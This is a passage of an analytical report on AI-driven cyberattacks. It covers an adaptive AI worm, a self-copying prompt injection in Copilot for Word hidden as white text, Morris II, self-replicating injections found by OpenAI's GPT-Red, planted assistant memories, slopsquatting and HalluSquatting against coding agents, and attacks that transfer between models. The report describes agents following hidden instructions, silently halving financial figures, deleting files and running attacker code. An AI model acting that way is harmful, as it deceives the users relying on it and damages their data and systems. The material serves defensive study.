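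These limits look low for a company that attackers target every day, but the calculation is somewhat biased against large providers. It treats attacks as independent and equally likely to succeed, although a provider that has blocked a technique once can usually block it again. It also assumes that any successful attack on the provider harms every customer, but a provider that keeps its customers' data well separated may lose only one customer's data.

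Geer, Jardine and Leverett also report that large organisations repair flaws slowly. In a sample of 300 organisations, those with more than 5,000 employees took 157 days longer than those with 500 or fewer to patch 75% of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. This is good evidence about companies with many computers of their own, but weaker evidence about market concentration, since a company can have many employees and a small market share, or the reverse.

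A 2016 attack provides more direct evidence of damage. It overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped computers find the internet addresses of websites, and disrupted about 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter, which had little in common except this supplier. If each company had run its own address service, an attack on one would not have affected the others, but each would have been less able to withstand heavy traffic.

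Costs also seem to grow faster than the number of victims. The median security incident cost $77,200 when it stayed within a single organisation and $999,500, or 13 times as much, when it spread to others. A spreading incident typically affected only about eight other organisations for each one where it began. The two groups of incidents may differ in other ways, so spreading may not explain the whole gap.

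Geer, Jardine and Leverett chose their cases mainly because good data existed, and they acknowledge that the selection was not systematic. The study supports the claim that concentration can increase risk and offers a plausible mechanism for each part, but it does not estimate how much the risk increases. They recommend more diversity, better measurement, insurance prices that reflect market share, and keeping some critical systems off shared networks.

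### The attacker's return

So far the chance of a ruinous flaw has been fixed at 10%, whatever the attacker stands to gain. But somebody has to find the flaw and build an attack on it, and a criminal will do this only if it pays. Suppose each victim yields $1,000:

| Cost of developing the attack | Against one platform with 1,000 victims | Against one of four platforms, with 250 victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
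| $500,000 | $500,000 profit | $250,000 loss |
| $100,000 | $900,000 profit | $150,000 profit |

When attacking each platform costs $500,000, dividing the victims among four platforms makes the attack unprofitable. Diversity then reduces the average loss as well as the worst case, because the criminal does not attack. When the cost is $100,000 per platform, the criminal can attack all four for $400,000 and still make $600,000 in profit. Governments whose aim is intelligence or sabotage may attack in either case.

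Adam O'Donnell, a security researcher, used a similar comparison to predict when criminals would start attacking Apple's Macintosh computers. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, applied game theory to the question. The model assumed that Windows users had antivirus software that stopped 80% of attacks and that Mac users had none, as MacSurfer explains. An attack on Windows therefore reaches 20% of its users, and an attack on Macs reaches all of theirs. The two are equally attractive when

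0.2 × Windows share = Mac share

If everyone uses either a Mac or a PC, a rational criminal will attack Macs only once they have one-sixth of the market, or about 17%.

Mass attacks on Macs began with a malicious program called Flashback, when Macs' share was only 11%, according to Sparrowvsrevolution in *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*. O'Donnell suggested that antivirus software on Windows might be better than the model had assumed. If it stopped about 88% of attacks, the model's threshold would be 11%, which matches the share when the attacks began. But O'Donnell offered this explanation afterwards, so the match is weak support for the model.

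The equation also leaves out the effort needed to develop an attack. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows, but there was no real market in Mac tools, so criminals targeting Macs had to learn new skills and build their own. Small platforms may have owed much of their safety to this extra work.

In Arce's (2016) model in *Malware and Market Share*, a platform's market share depends on how vulnerable it is compared with its competitor, so the market leader has to keep spending more on security to hold its place.

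Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave the most general account of these costs. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, he calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. A worm is scalable because infecting the second million victims costs its writer very little, while an attack that needs separate work on each victim is not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a criminal might get into somebody's bank account by guessing that the password is their dog's name, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Attackers who work this way have to choose victims with more money than average, who are often hard to identify.

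Monoculture makes attacks easier to scale because an attack developed once works against every victim. Diversity forces attackers to do additional work for each kind of system. The strength of this defence depends on how much effort that work takes, which AI may greatly reduce.

### An AI worm that adapted to each machine

A team led from the University of Toronto tested this in 2026 with a worm that planned a separate attack on every machine it found (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They built it around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They released it in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The machines' weaknesses ranged from programming errors to unchanged factory passwords.

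The worm examined what was running on each target machine, identified a possible weakness and tried to exploit it. If it succeeded, it took control of the machine and started a copy of itself, which looked for further targets. A captured machine with a graphics processor could run its own copy of the model, and copies of the worm on weaker machines could send their queries to it.

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote, but when one copy failed, another could try again in a different way.

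This is a serious problem for the premise that diversity raises attackers' costs. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so a machine without a matching flaw was safe from them. The Toronto worm needed some flaw on each machine, but not the same one. In Herley's terms, it turned individually planned attacks into scalable ones. Suppose the criminal in the earlier example spent $500,000 on one adaptive worm instead of on an attack for one platform. If the worm reached 62% of the 1,000 organisations, it would bring in $620,000 and make a profit, no matter how many platforms they used.

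Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero, because the victims' machines do the computing. This leaves out the cost of building the worm and of turning access into money. Herley found that turning access into money is often the hardest step. For example, banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, and most stolen passwords are worth nothing. An adaptive worm does not automatically remove these obstacles.

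Diversity still seemed to slow the worm. It had more trouble with Windows command tools and web applications than with common Linux services, probably because its model was trained on fewer examples of them. It also took days to spread, while Slammer took minutes.

The worm could also exploit flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Three machines had such flaws, and when the researchers supplied public information about the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This strengthens the case for uniform systems in one respect, because owners will have less time to install patches, and identical computers are easier to patch quickly. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, said in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws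 before a worm finds them.

AI providers could do little to stop a worm like this. They can refuse requests and close accounts on their own services, but the worm ran an open-weight model on machines it had captured.

The laboratory network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. The researchers had put at least one weakness in every machine, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection software. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself. During the main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of graphics processors, so it may have spread faster than it would have from a single captured machine. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

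The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* calls every online device a potential target, which goes well beyond the experiment's 33 machines with known weaknesses. The experiment shows that a mixture of systems did not stop the worm. Because it did not include a uniform network for comparison, it does not show how much further or faster the worm would have spread if all the machines had been alike.

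## Self-copying instructions in Copilot for Word

A worm can also be a passage of text. If an AI model reads the text, follows the instructions in it and copies them into its output, that output can infect the next model that reads it. On 28 July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that this works in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI assistant for drafting and editing documents. The worm is a prompt injection that copies itself, so it needs no macro or programming error in Word. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

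### Morris II, 2024

The idea comes from an experiment by Stav Cohen of the Israel Institute of Technology, Ron Bitton of the software company Intuit and Ben Nassi of Cornell Tech. In 2024 they built a worm called Morris II, named after one that spread across the internet in 1988. It used a "self-replicating prompt", a passage that makes a model repeat it in its answer. AI email assistants passed the prompt to each other, and it made them steal data and send spam. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that the team tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA.

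Morris II ran only in a laboratory, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. It showed that models would pass on self-copying instructions, but not how well this would work in a widely used office product with its own safeguards. Måløy tested this in one such product. In *AI Worming through Word*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had often seen white text hidden on a white background, for example in job applications, but never a version designed to copy itself.

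### How the text spreads

Måløy has kept the exact wording of his prompt secret but explained how the attack works. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* gives the steps:

1. The attacker writes instructions in small white letters on the white background of a Word document, and shares the document with the victim. The attacker does not need access to the victim's Microsoft account.
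2. The victim asks Copilot to draft or edit something else and attaches the document as source material. In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot can also search the victim's files on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and choose the document by itself.
3. Copilot follows the hidden instructions as if they were part of the victim's request. In the demonstration, it halved every financial figure in a quarterly report.
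4. Copilot copies the instructions into the new report, also in white, and mentions neither change to the user.
5. When somebody uses the new report as a source for another draft, the same thing happens again.

Deleting the attacker's document doesn't stop the spread, because the report now carries the instructions too.

People cannot see white text on a white background, but Copilot's model can read it. A Word file stores each letter's colour and size separately from the letter itself, and Copilot discards this formatting before it sends the text to the model, so a tiny white sentence arrives in the same form as a large black heading. The security analyst Brendan Smith points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that Word's Document Inspector, which looks for hidden content, misses such text. A user can find it by selecting everything in a copy of the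 document and setting the font colour to automatic.

Each step in the worm's spread requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is among Copilot's sources. Måløy's test did not show any effect from receiving, previewing or opening an infected document. Unlike Melissa, which mailed itself out, this worm also depends on people to share the document. Work IQ speeds up the spread because users no longer have to pick the infected file, though they still have to ask for a draft.

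A slow worm can also be hard to notice. Melissa was easy to spot because it flooded mail servers, while infected reports circulate like any other office document. They come from real employees, which makes the source difficult to trace, according to Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026). Måløy suggests that every generated document should carry a record of its sources and the changes the model made. The record would not prevent an infection, but investigators could use it to trace one to its origin.

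Halving figures, as the demonstration did, would probably expose the worm eventually. If a second report took its figures from the first, Copilot could halve them again, and $8 million would become $2 million in two steps. An attacker who changed a single figure would be much harder to catch.

### Microsoft's two fixes

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature that blocked his original wording, but he got past it the same week by rewording. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had succeeded again, this time with the newer GPT-5.6. He then gave Microsoft another two weeks and published 144 days after his report, compared with the usual 90, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's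 Copilot for Word worm*.

Microsoft told the technology news site The Register that it had addressed the findings Måløy reported, but Måløy wrote that neither fix had closed off this class of attack. Microsoft also said that it uses several layers of safeguards, and it advised customers to review AI-generated content before using or sharing it.

Both statements can be true. The fixes blocked the prompts that Måløy first submitted, but modified prompts still worked, according to CyberInsider (2026). Måløy's description is more useful to customers, since a real attacker would not choose wording that Microsoft already blocks. On 1 August, Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, still described the attack as unfixed. That was only four days after publication, so it does not show whether Microsoft has since found a better fix.

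Blocking one wording can still help against a worm. As long as Copilot copies the text accurately, every infected document contains the same instructions. If Microsoft blocks those instructions, all the copies stop working at once, without anyone having to find or clean the documents. In 2000, by contrast, Outlook users each had to download a repair. Microsoft had already made a central fix in 2025 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed internal emails and files. It said that customers did not have to do anything, according to Fortune (2025).

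The attacker then has to start again with new wording and a new document. But finding new wording may not take long, because anyone with a Copilot subscription can test wording on the same service the victims use. Måløy needed less than a week in April and about a day in July.

### Whether a model can judge what it reads

Måløy thinks the problem lies in how these models work. A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once. Copilot's contains Microsoft's instructions, the user's request and the source documents. To decide whether a passage is an attack, the model has to read it, and by then the passage is already influencing the decision. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." He compares this to running a suspicious program to find out whether it is safe.

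A second model that checks documents before the first one reads them would have the same weakness, because it has to read them too. It would also need to be roughly as capable as the first model to recognise a sophisticated attack.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection against AI browsers will probably never go away completely (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). In June 2026, Microsoft wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", according to The Next Web.

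But a model can be influenced by a text without obeying it. A bank clerk has to read a forged letter to judge it, and most clerks can learn to spot most forgeries. Models can apparently learn this too. OpenAI has trained its recent models against GPT-Red, a model it built to attack them. One of GPT-Red's early techniques fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The newer model also resists more than 97% of the attacks in several tests that hide instructions in web pages and developer tools. If reading an attack always corrupted the model's judgement, training could not have made this much difference. Måløy's argument is a good reason to doubt that any model will be perfectly safe, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can become much safer.

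A low average success rate across many injections is a poor guide to how well the best one would spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings, and each independently has a 3.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 98%. The attacker would put that wording in the worm, and it might then work on most later attempts because the next user's Copilot runs the same model.

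Måløy's argument also covers only defences that depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule without understanding the text. For example, Word could remove text that has the same colour as its background before the model receives it, or prevent Copilot from writing text that readers cannot see. The first rule would have stopped this demonstration. An attacker could respond by putting the instructions in visible text in a long appendix that people are unlikely to read, but a reviewer would then have a chance of noticing them.

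Fixed rules have drawbacks, as Microsoft found when it restricted Outlook in 2000. Smith notes that templates, redactions and work to make documents accessible can also leave text that is hard to see, so a strict rule against such text would damage some legitimate files. Microsoft also cannot simply make Copilot ignore every instruction in a source document, because a user may attach the company's style guide for Copilot to follow.

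### The reproduction number of a document worm

The spread of infected documents depends on how often people reuse them and how often Copilot copies the hidden text:

reproduction number = drafts made from each infected document × share of drafts into which Copilot copies the text

If people use each infected document as a source for four new drafts, and Copilot copies the instructions into 30% of them, the reproduction number is 1.2 and the worm keeps spreading. If better safeguards cut the copying rate to 20%, the number falls to 0.8 and the worm dies out. These rates are invented, since Måløy's demonstration shows that copying can happen but not how often it would happen in offices.

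| Case | Drafts from each infected document | Share copied | Reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Better safeguards | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Better safeguards, but Copilot picks more sources by itself | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| No new safeguards, but users remove a third of the copies | 4 | 20% after removal | 0.8 |

A partial fix can therefore end an outbreak. Starting from 100 infected documents, a reproduction number of 1.2 leads to more than 22,000 infected documents after 20 rounds of drafting. At 0.8, the worm infects about 400 more documents and then stops. But those 400 may include a budget or a contract, and Copilot may alter the figures in other drafts without copying the instructions. A falsified report also misleads colleagues who never use Copilot. The reproduction number doesn't measure any of this harm because it counts only infected documents.

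Microsoft could also undo the benefit of better safeguards by making Copilot more useful. In the third case, the safeguards are as good as in the second, but the worm grows again because Copilot searches for sources more often. With four drafts per document, the worm grows if the copying rate is above 25%. With ten drafts, that threshold would fall to 10%.

Even if the average is four, some documents can be reused far more than others. Most office documents are probably never reused, while a template for monthly reports may be a source for dozens. If 90 of 100 infected documents are never reused and the other ten are each reused 40 times, the average is four. An organisation in that position would get most of the benefit by protecting its templates. Following Smith's advice to keep approved source material apart from incoming files would roughly do this, and would also limit what Copilot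 can find by itself.

### OpenAI's simulated agents

The Word worm needs people to share documents and ask for drafts. An agent that can send messages could do both. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own models could copy prompt injections in this way (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI had given GPT-Red the goals of making an agent do something harmful and making it repeat the injection where others could read it. GPT-Red found the first examples in June.

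In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. The email contained hidden instructions, and the agent replied in Spanish and quoted the whole message, so its reply carried the instructions too. In another example, a false system warning inside a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third agent followed a trail of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and then reposted the injected instructions there.

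The email and file examples worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, while the Slack example worked on the stronger GPT-5.5, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). Microsoft brought GPT-5.5 into Copilot for Word in July as its second fix.

All of this happened in simulations, and each published example shows one agent copying the text once. Måløy went further by showing an infected document infecting another. An outbreak would also take more than a single copy. An email reply goes mainly to the person who sent the message, so the worm would have to get into group replies or new messages to reach many mailboxes.

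OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacks it uses in training, and expects future models to resist it better. This should reduce the share of injections that agents copy, but spread also depends on how many people have an agent reading their mail. Suppose an infected agent writes to 50 contacts, 10% of them have such an agent, and 10% of those agents pass the injection on. The reproduction number is then 0.5. If 40% of the contacts have agents, it rises to 2, even though the models are no more vulnerable. Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots will raise this share as more people let them watch their email.

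In August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler predicted in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers would collect email addresses and other targets, then wait until most people had AI reading their messages and strike in late 2026 or early 2027. He gives no evidence that anybody is preparing such an attack. His scenario also requires injections that work on the leading models of several companies, which is a harder task than Måløy's.

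### Planted recommendations in actual use

None of these worms is known to have harmed a real organisation. Smith found no evidence of actual attacks in Måløy's report, and OpenAI said it had seen self-copying injections only in training and testing.

However, companies already plant instructions in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to influence what an assistant would recommend later. The companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products, and several of the prompts concerned health or financial advice.

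Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a request already filled in, and many can remember facts between conversations. In this method, a company puts a button on its website that offers an AI summary of the page. The button's link opens a chat with a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user may get biased advice weeks later without knowing why. One of Måløy's two other Copilot findings in 2026 also involved a web page that planted a lasting memory.

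These prompts do not copy themselves, and each new victim has to click a link. But they get around one of the main defences against prompt injection. A model trained to ignore all instructions in documents and web pages could still follow these prompts, because they arrive in the box where the user normally types.

The attempts targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. A company can try all five with very little effort because they accept similar links and free tools generate the buttons. Microsoft traced the practice to these tools, which their makers advertise as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers. The attack is scalable in Cormac Herley's sense, and it is worthwhile even if each planted memory brings only a small benefit.

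Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. The results varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour reported earlier in Copilot no longer occurred when Microsoft tested it. The provider can block such prompts for everyone, but a memory already saved may stay until the user finds and deletes it. Most assistants list their saved memories on a settings page.

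## False software names that many AI assistants repeat

An AI model can send many users to the same wrong place even if nobody has planted instructions for it to read. Programmers build most software partly out of packages, which are reusable pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). When a programmer asks an AI model for code, the model usually also names packages to install. Some of these packages do not exist, because the model has made up names that sound right.

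An invented name is normally harmless because the installation fails. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can register an unused name for free, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask a popular model questions, note the names it invents, and publish a malicious package under one of them. A user who later gets that name from the model and installs it receives the attacker's package, which can run code on the user's computer.

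Security specialists call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, an older trick that exploits people's typing mistakes. Each misspelt name catches only a few people because typing mistakes vary from person to person. Users of the same model share its mistakes, which an attacker can discover by using the same service.

### Repeated inventions in 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) was the first large study to measure how often AI models recommend software packages that do not exist. The researchers asked 16 models programming questions, collected 576,000 code samples, and compared the recommended packages with lists of those that existed in January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. All the commercial models came from OpenAI, so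 the lower rate may not hold for other providers.

An attacker needs invented names that come up repeatedly. To measure how often they do, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore discard the one-off names after a few tries and register only those that recur. Restricting the models to their most likely next words did not reduce the number of invented names, so many of them seem to be stable errors rather than random ones.

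The 43% is probably too high for a group of real users, because the test repeated each question word for word and people phrase their requests differently. The study also found that 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model, so most names would have put only one model's users at risk.

### Five newer models in 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as the best models of 2024. The open-weight model was no worse than the others. These rates may be slightly too low, because the questions had been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. The models had no search tool, though many coding assistants now do.

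All five models invented 104 of the same names. (Earlier versions of the paper reported 127, but some of those came from correct code.) The 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the models invented, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). These errors transfer between companies' models, as some jailbreaks do, so a customer who switches provider is no safer from them. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials and documentation.

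An attacker cannot register all of these names. When Churilov disclosed the earlier list, PyPI's security team judged that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names, and the security company Socket judged the same of 12 JavaScript names, for a total of 53. All 12 JavaScript names are still on the shorter list, but PyPI did not say which 41 Python names it meant, so Churilov could not update the total. *PEP 752* says that PyPI refuses names that are easy to confuse with an existing project's. This rule probably excludes many of the shared names, since 54 of the 104 differ from a real package's name by only one character.

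### HalluSquatting

An agent fetches software itself, so the user may never see the false name. In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues, a team that included the three creators of Morris II, described an attack on agents that they call HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They began with GitHub, a website where programmers share projects in folders called repositories. A repository's address contains the names of its owner and the project. People tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask the assistant to download the project and leave it to supply the owner's name.

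If the model guesses an owner's name that nobody has registered, an attacker can register it and use it to publish a repository that has the project's name and contains a prompt injection. An agent that downloads the repository may then follow the injected instructions and run the attacker's program. The attacker does not have to send the victim an email or document, or even know who the victim is.

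Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the new projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones, probably because most of the new projects appeared after the models' training data ended. An attacker would choose new, popular projects, but the 92.4% is not an estimate of the error rate for ordinary requests.

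A wrong owner also doesn't always help an attacker. Many of the guessed accounts already belonged to somebody else, and only 27% of the answers pointed to an account that anyone could have registered. But the models often gave the same answers. For two of the ten new projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address, and for every project at least one unregistered address was among the ten most likely answers.

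The team then tested complete attacks on six coding assistants, using one trending project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They also tested three personal assistants that install "skills" (add-ons containing instructions and programs) from the ClawHub marketplace. These assistants got names wrong in a different way, by dropping a word from the skill's name or using its catalogue title instead of its registered name.

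| Assistant and model | Trials | Fetched the false copy | Ran the attacker's program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 35% | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 20 | 85% | 30% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 100% | 65% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 | 100% | 40% |
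| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 each | 100% | 100% |

The overall success rate was thus 20% to 65% for coding assistants and 40% to 100% for personal assistants. GPT-5.4 Codex did best among the personal assistants because it read the skill's programs before running them and sometimes refused.

With so few trials, the true rates are uncertain. A result of 20% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and ten successes out of ten with a true rate as low as 72%. Spira and colleagues also picked skills whose names they expected to cause trouble. They published only harmless copies and added the malicious parts on their own machines, so they did not test the attack against GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks. They think attackers could get past those checks, and cite a study that found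 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

### How reach grows with requests and repetition

The number of victims depends on how many people ask and how often they get the attacker's name:

victims = requests × share of answers with the attacker's name × share of users who go ahead

Suppose 20,000 people ask an assistant for a new project in one month, 30% of the answers give the same false address, and half of those users or their agents go ahead. One registration then catches 3,000 people. Some further invented cases show what changes the result:

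| Case | Requests | Answers with the attacker's name | Go ahead | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 20,000 | 30% | 50% | 3,000 |
| Ten times as many users | 200,000 | 30% | 50% | 30,000 |
| The model rarely repeats the same false address | 20,000 | 0.3% | 50% | 30 |
| An obscure project | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 |
| The assistant usually searches first | 20,000 | 2% | 50% | 200 |

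The attacker does the same work in every case, so this attack is scalable in Herley's sense. Finding the names is also cheap. Churilov's experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees for nearly 200,000 answers.

The average rate at which a model invents names is a poor guide to the danger. If a model invents names in 20% of 20,000 answers, spread evenly over 1,000 different names, each name appears four times. If another model invents a name in only 3% of 20,000 answers, but it is always the same name, that name appears 600 times.

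### Registrations and malware so far

An early test suggested that people do install packages that models have invented. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli" and published a harmless one under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include automatic copying by other websites and security scanners, so fewer people than that installed it.

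An invented name can also spread after a model has produced it only once. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found 237 GitHub repositories with instructions for AI agents to use react-codeshift, an invented package whose name seems to blend two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces them all to a set of 47 AI-written skills from October 2025, which other people had copied without checking. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could. After the first day, the package had one to four downloads a day, probably from agents following the copied instructions, and nobody was harmed.

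The PhantomRaven campaign, discovered in October 2025, used real malware, but its link to AI is unproven. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* counted 126 malicious npm packages, with more than 86,000 downloads, that stole programmers' access credentials. Koi Security believes the attacker chose names that AI models invent, such as "unused-imports" in place of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", but it reports no test in which a model suggested these names. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) instead describes the packages as imitating well-known brands or posing as tools for AI agents, and Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks* calls "unused-imports" only potentially intentional slopsquatting.

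Churilov provides the best evidence on how often people register invented names. Within about six months of the experiment, people had registered 25 of the 2,282, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

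The list of names shared by all five models was accidentally public for most of that time. Those names were no more likely to be registered than the unpublished ones, although the comparison was too small to detect an increase smaller than about tenfold. So attackers do not yet seem to be collecting invented names on a large scale.

None of these cases is a confirmed instance of someone installing malware because a model invented its name. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists HalluSquatting as an incident with actual harm, but Spira and colleagues attacked only their own machines.

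### Remedies and who can apply them

Programmers are usually advised to check that a package exists before installing it, but this check doesn't protect them if an attacker has registered the name. It catches only unregistered names, which are harmless anyway, whether a user does it by hand or the maker of an assistant automates it. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four invented names from a recent paper and found that all four now existed on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, and the user needs "tabula-py" instead.

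A better check also examines the package's registry record. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combined a lookup with a program that evaluates packages using ten features of their names and registry records. The system produced code without invented names in 76% of runs, on prompts that included some designed to elicit such names. A company can be stricter and allow its programmers and agents to install only approved packages. Even this restriction does not help if an attacker tampers with a genuine package, as happened with LiteLLM in 2026.

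Model developers can make invented package names rarer. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) cut them by 88% in *LLM Ghostbusters* by retraining a model to unlearn them, without making it worse at programming. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that giving them information about real packages as they answered reduced invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5% on average. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to monitor package names while the model is still writing them. However, if a method relies on the registry to determine which packages are real, an attacker can fool it by registering the invented names first.

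Registries can reserve likely names so that attackers cannot register them. PyPI's administrators already prohibit some common mistakes, such as "requirements.txt", which people type when they mean to install from a file of that name. Volunteers have also tried registering likely names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on a Python forum, another user told them that this broke PyPI's rules and that they should ask the administrators to prohibit the names. Churilov's results suggest that reserving a short list of names could help a lot, because the 104 shared names come up so often. The other 2,178 names would be much harder to keep up with, especially as models change.

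This would be harder for GitHub. Spira and colleagues suggest it could forbid a new repository from using an existing project's name under a different owner. But programmers constantly copy projects to their own accounts to work on them, usually under the same name, so a strict rule would disrupt ordinary work.

The most promising remedy for agents is to search the web before downloading. In tests with the coding assistant Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the assistant searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to download a project, but in only 2% when asked to print the command for doing so. The assistant's maker could make its software require a search before every download, and one update would then protect all its users. Even with a search,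 though, the assistant was wrong about half the time for one project whose name was easily confused with another's.

The attack requires a model that generates a false name, an assistant that uses the name without checking it, and a platform that lets strangers register it. Several of the companies involved did not treat the problem as their responsibility. GitHub told Spira and colleagues that the risk came from AI models and assistants, not from a flaw in GitHub. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor replied that it fell outside their programmes for rewarding reports of security flaws. Google passed the report to its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub was evaluating reserved names and a compulsory search before installation.

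## Attacks that work on models from different companies

A business worried about flaws in one company's model can also buy from a second company, but this helps less the more flaws the two models share. In the earlier example, four platforms protected against total failure only because their flaws were independent. The flaws in AI models from different companies are not very independent. The models generate many of the same nonexistent package names, and some attacks made for one company's model also work on another's, which researchers call transfer.

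### What separately built models share

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems can have in common. The list is meant for companies that use AI both to write software and to check it, but it also suits a customer with two providers:

| What the two systems may share | Possible result | Does a second provider help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text and code | The same mistakes, and exposure to the same poisoned data | Usually not |
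| Ancestry, such as a common base model or teacher | Attacks that transfer, and very similar errors | Partly |
| Training methods, including safety training | The same habits of refusing requests | Yes |
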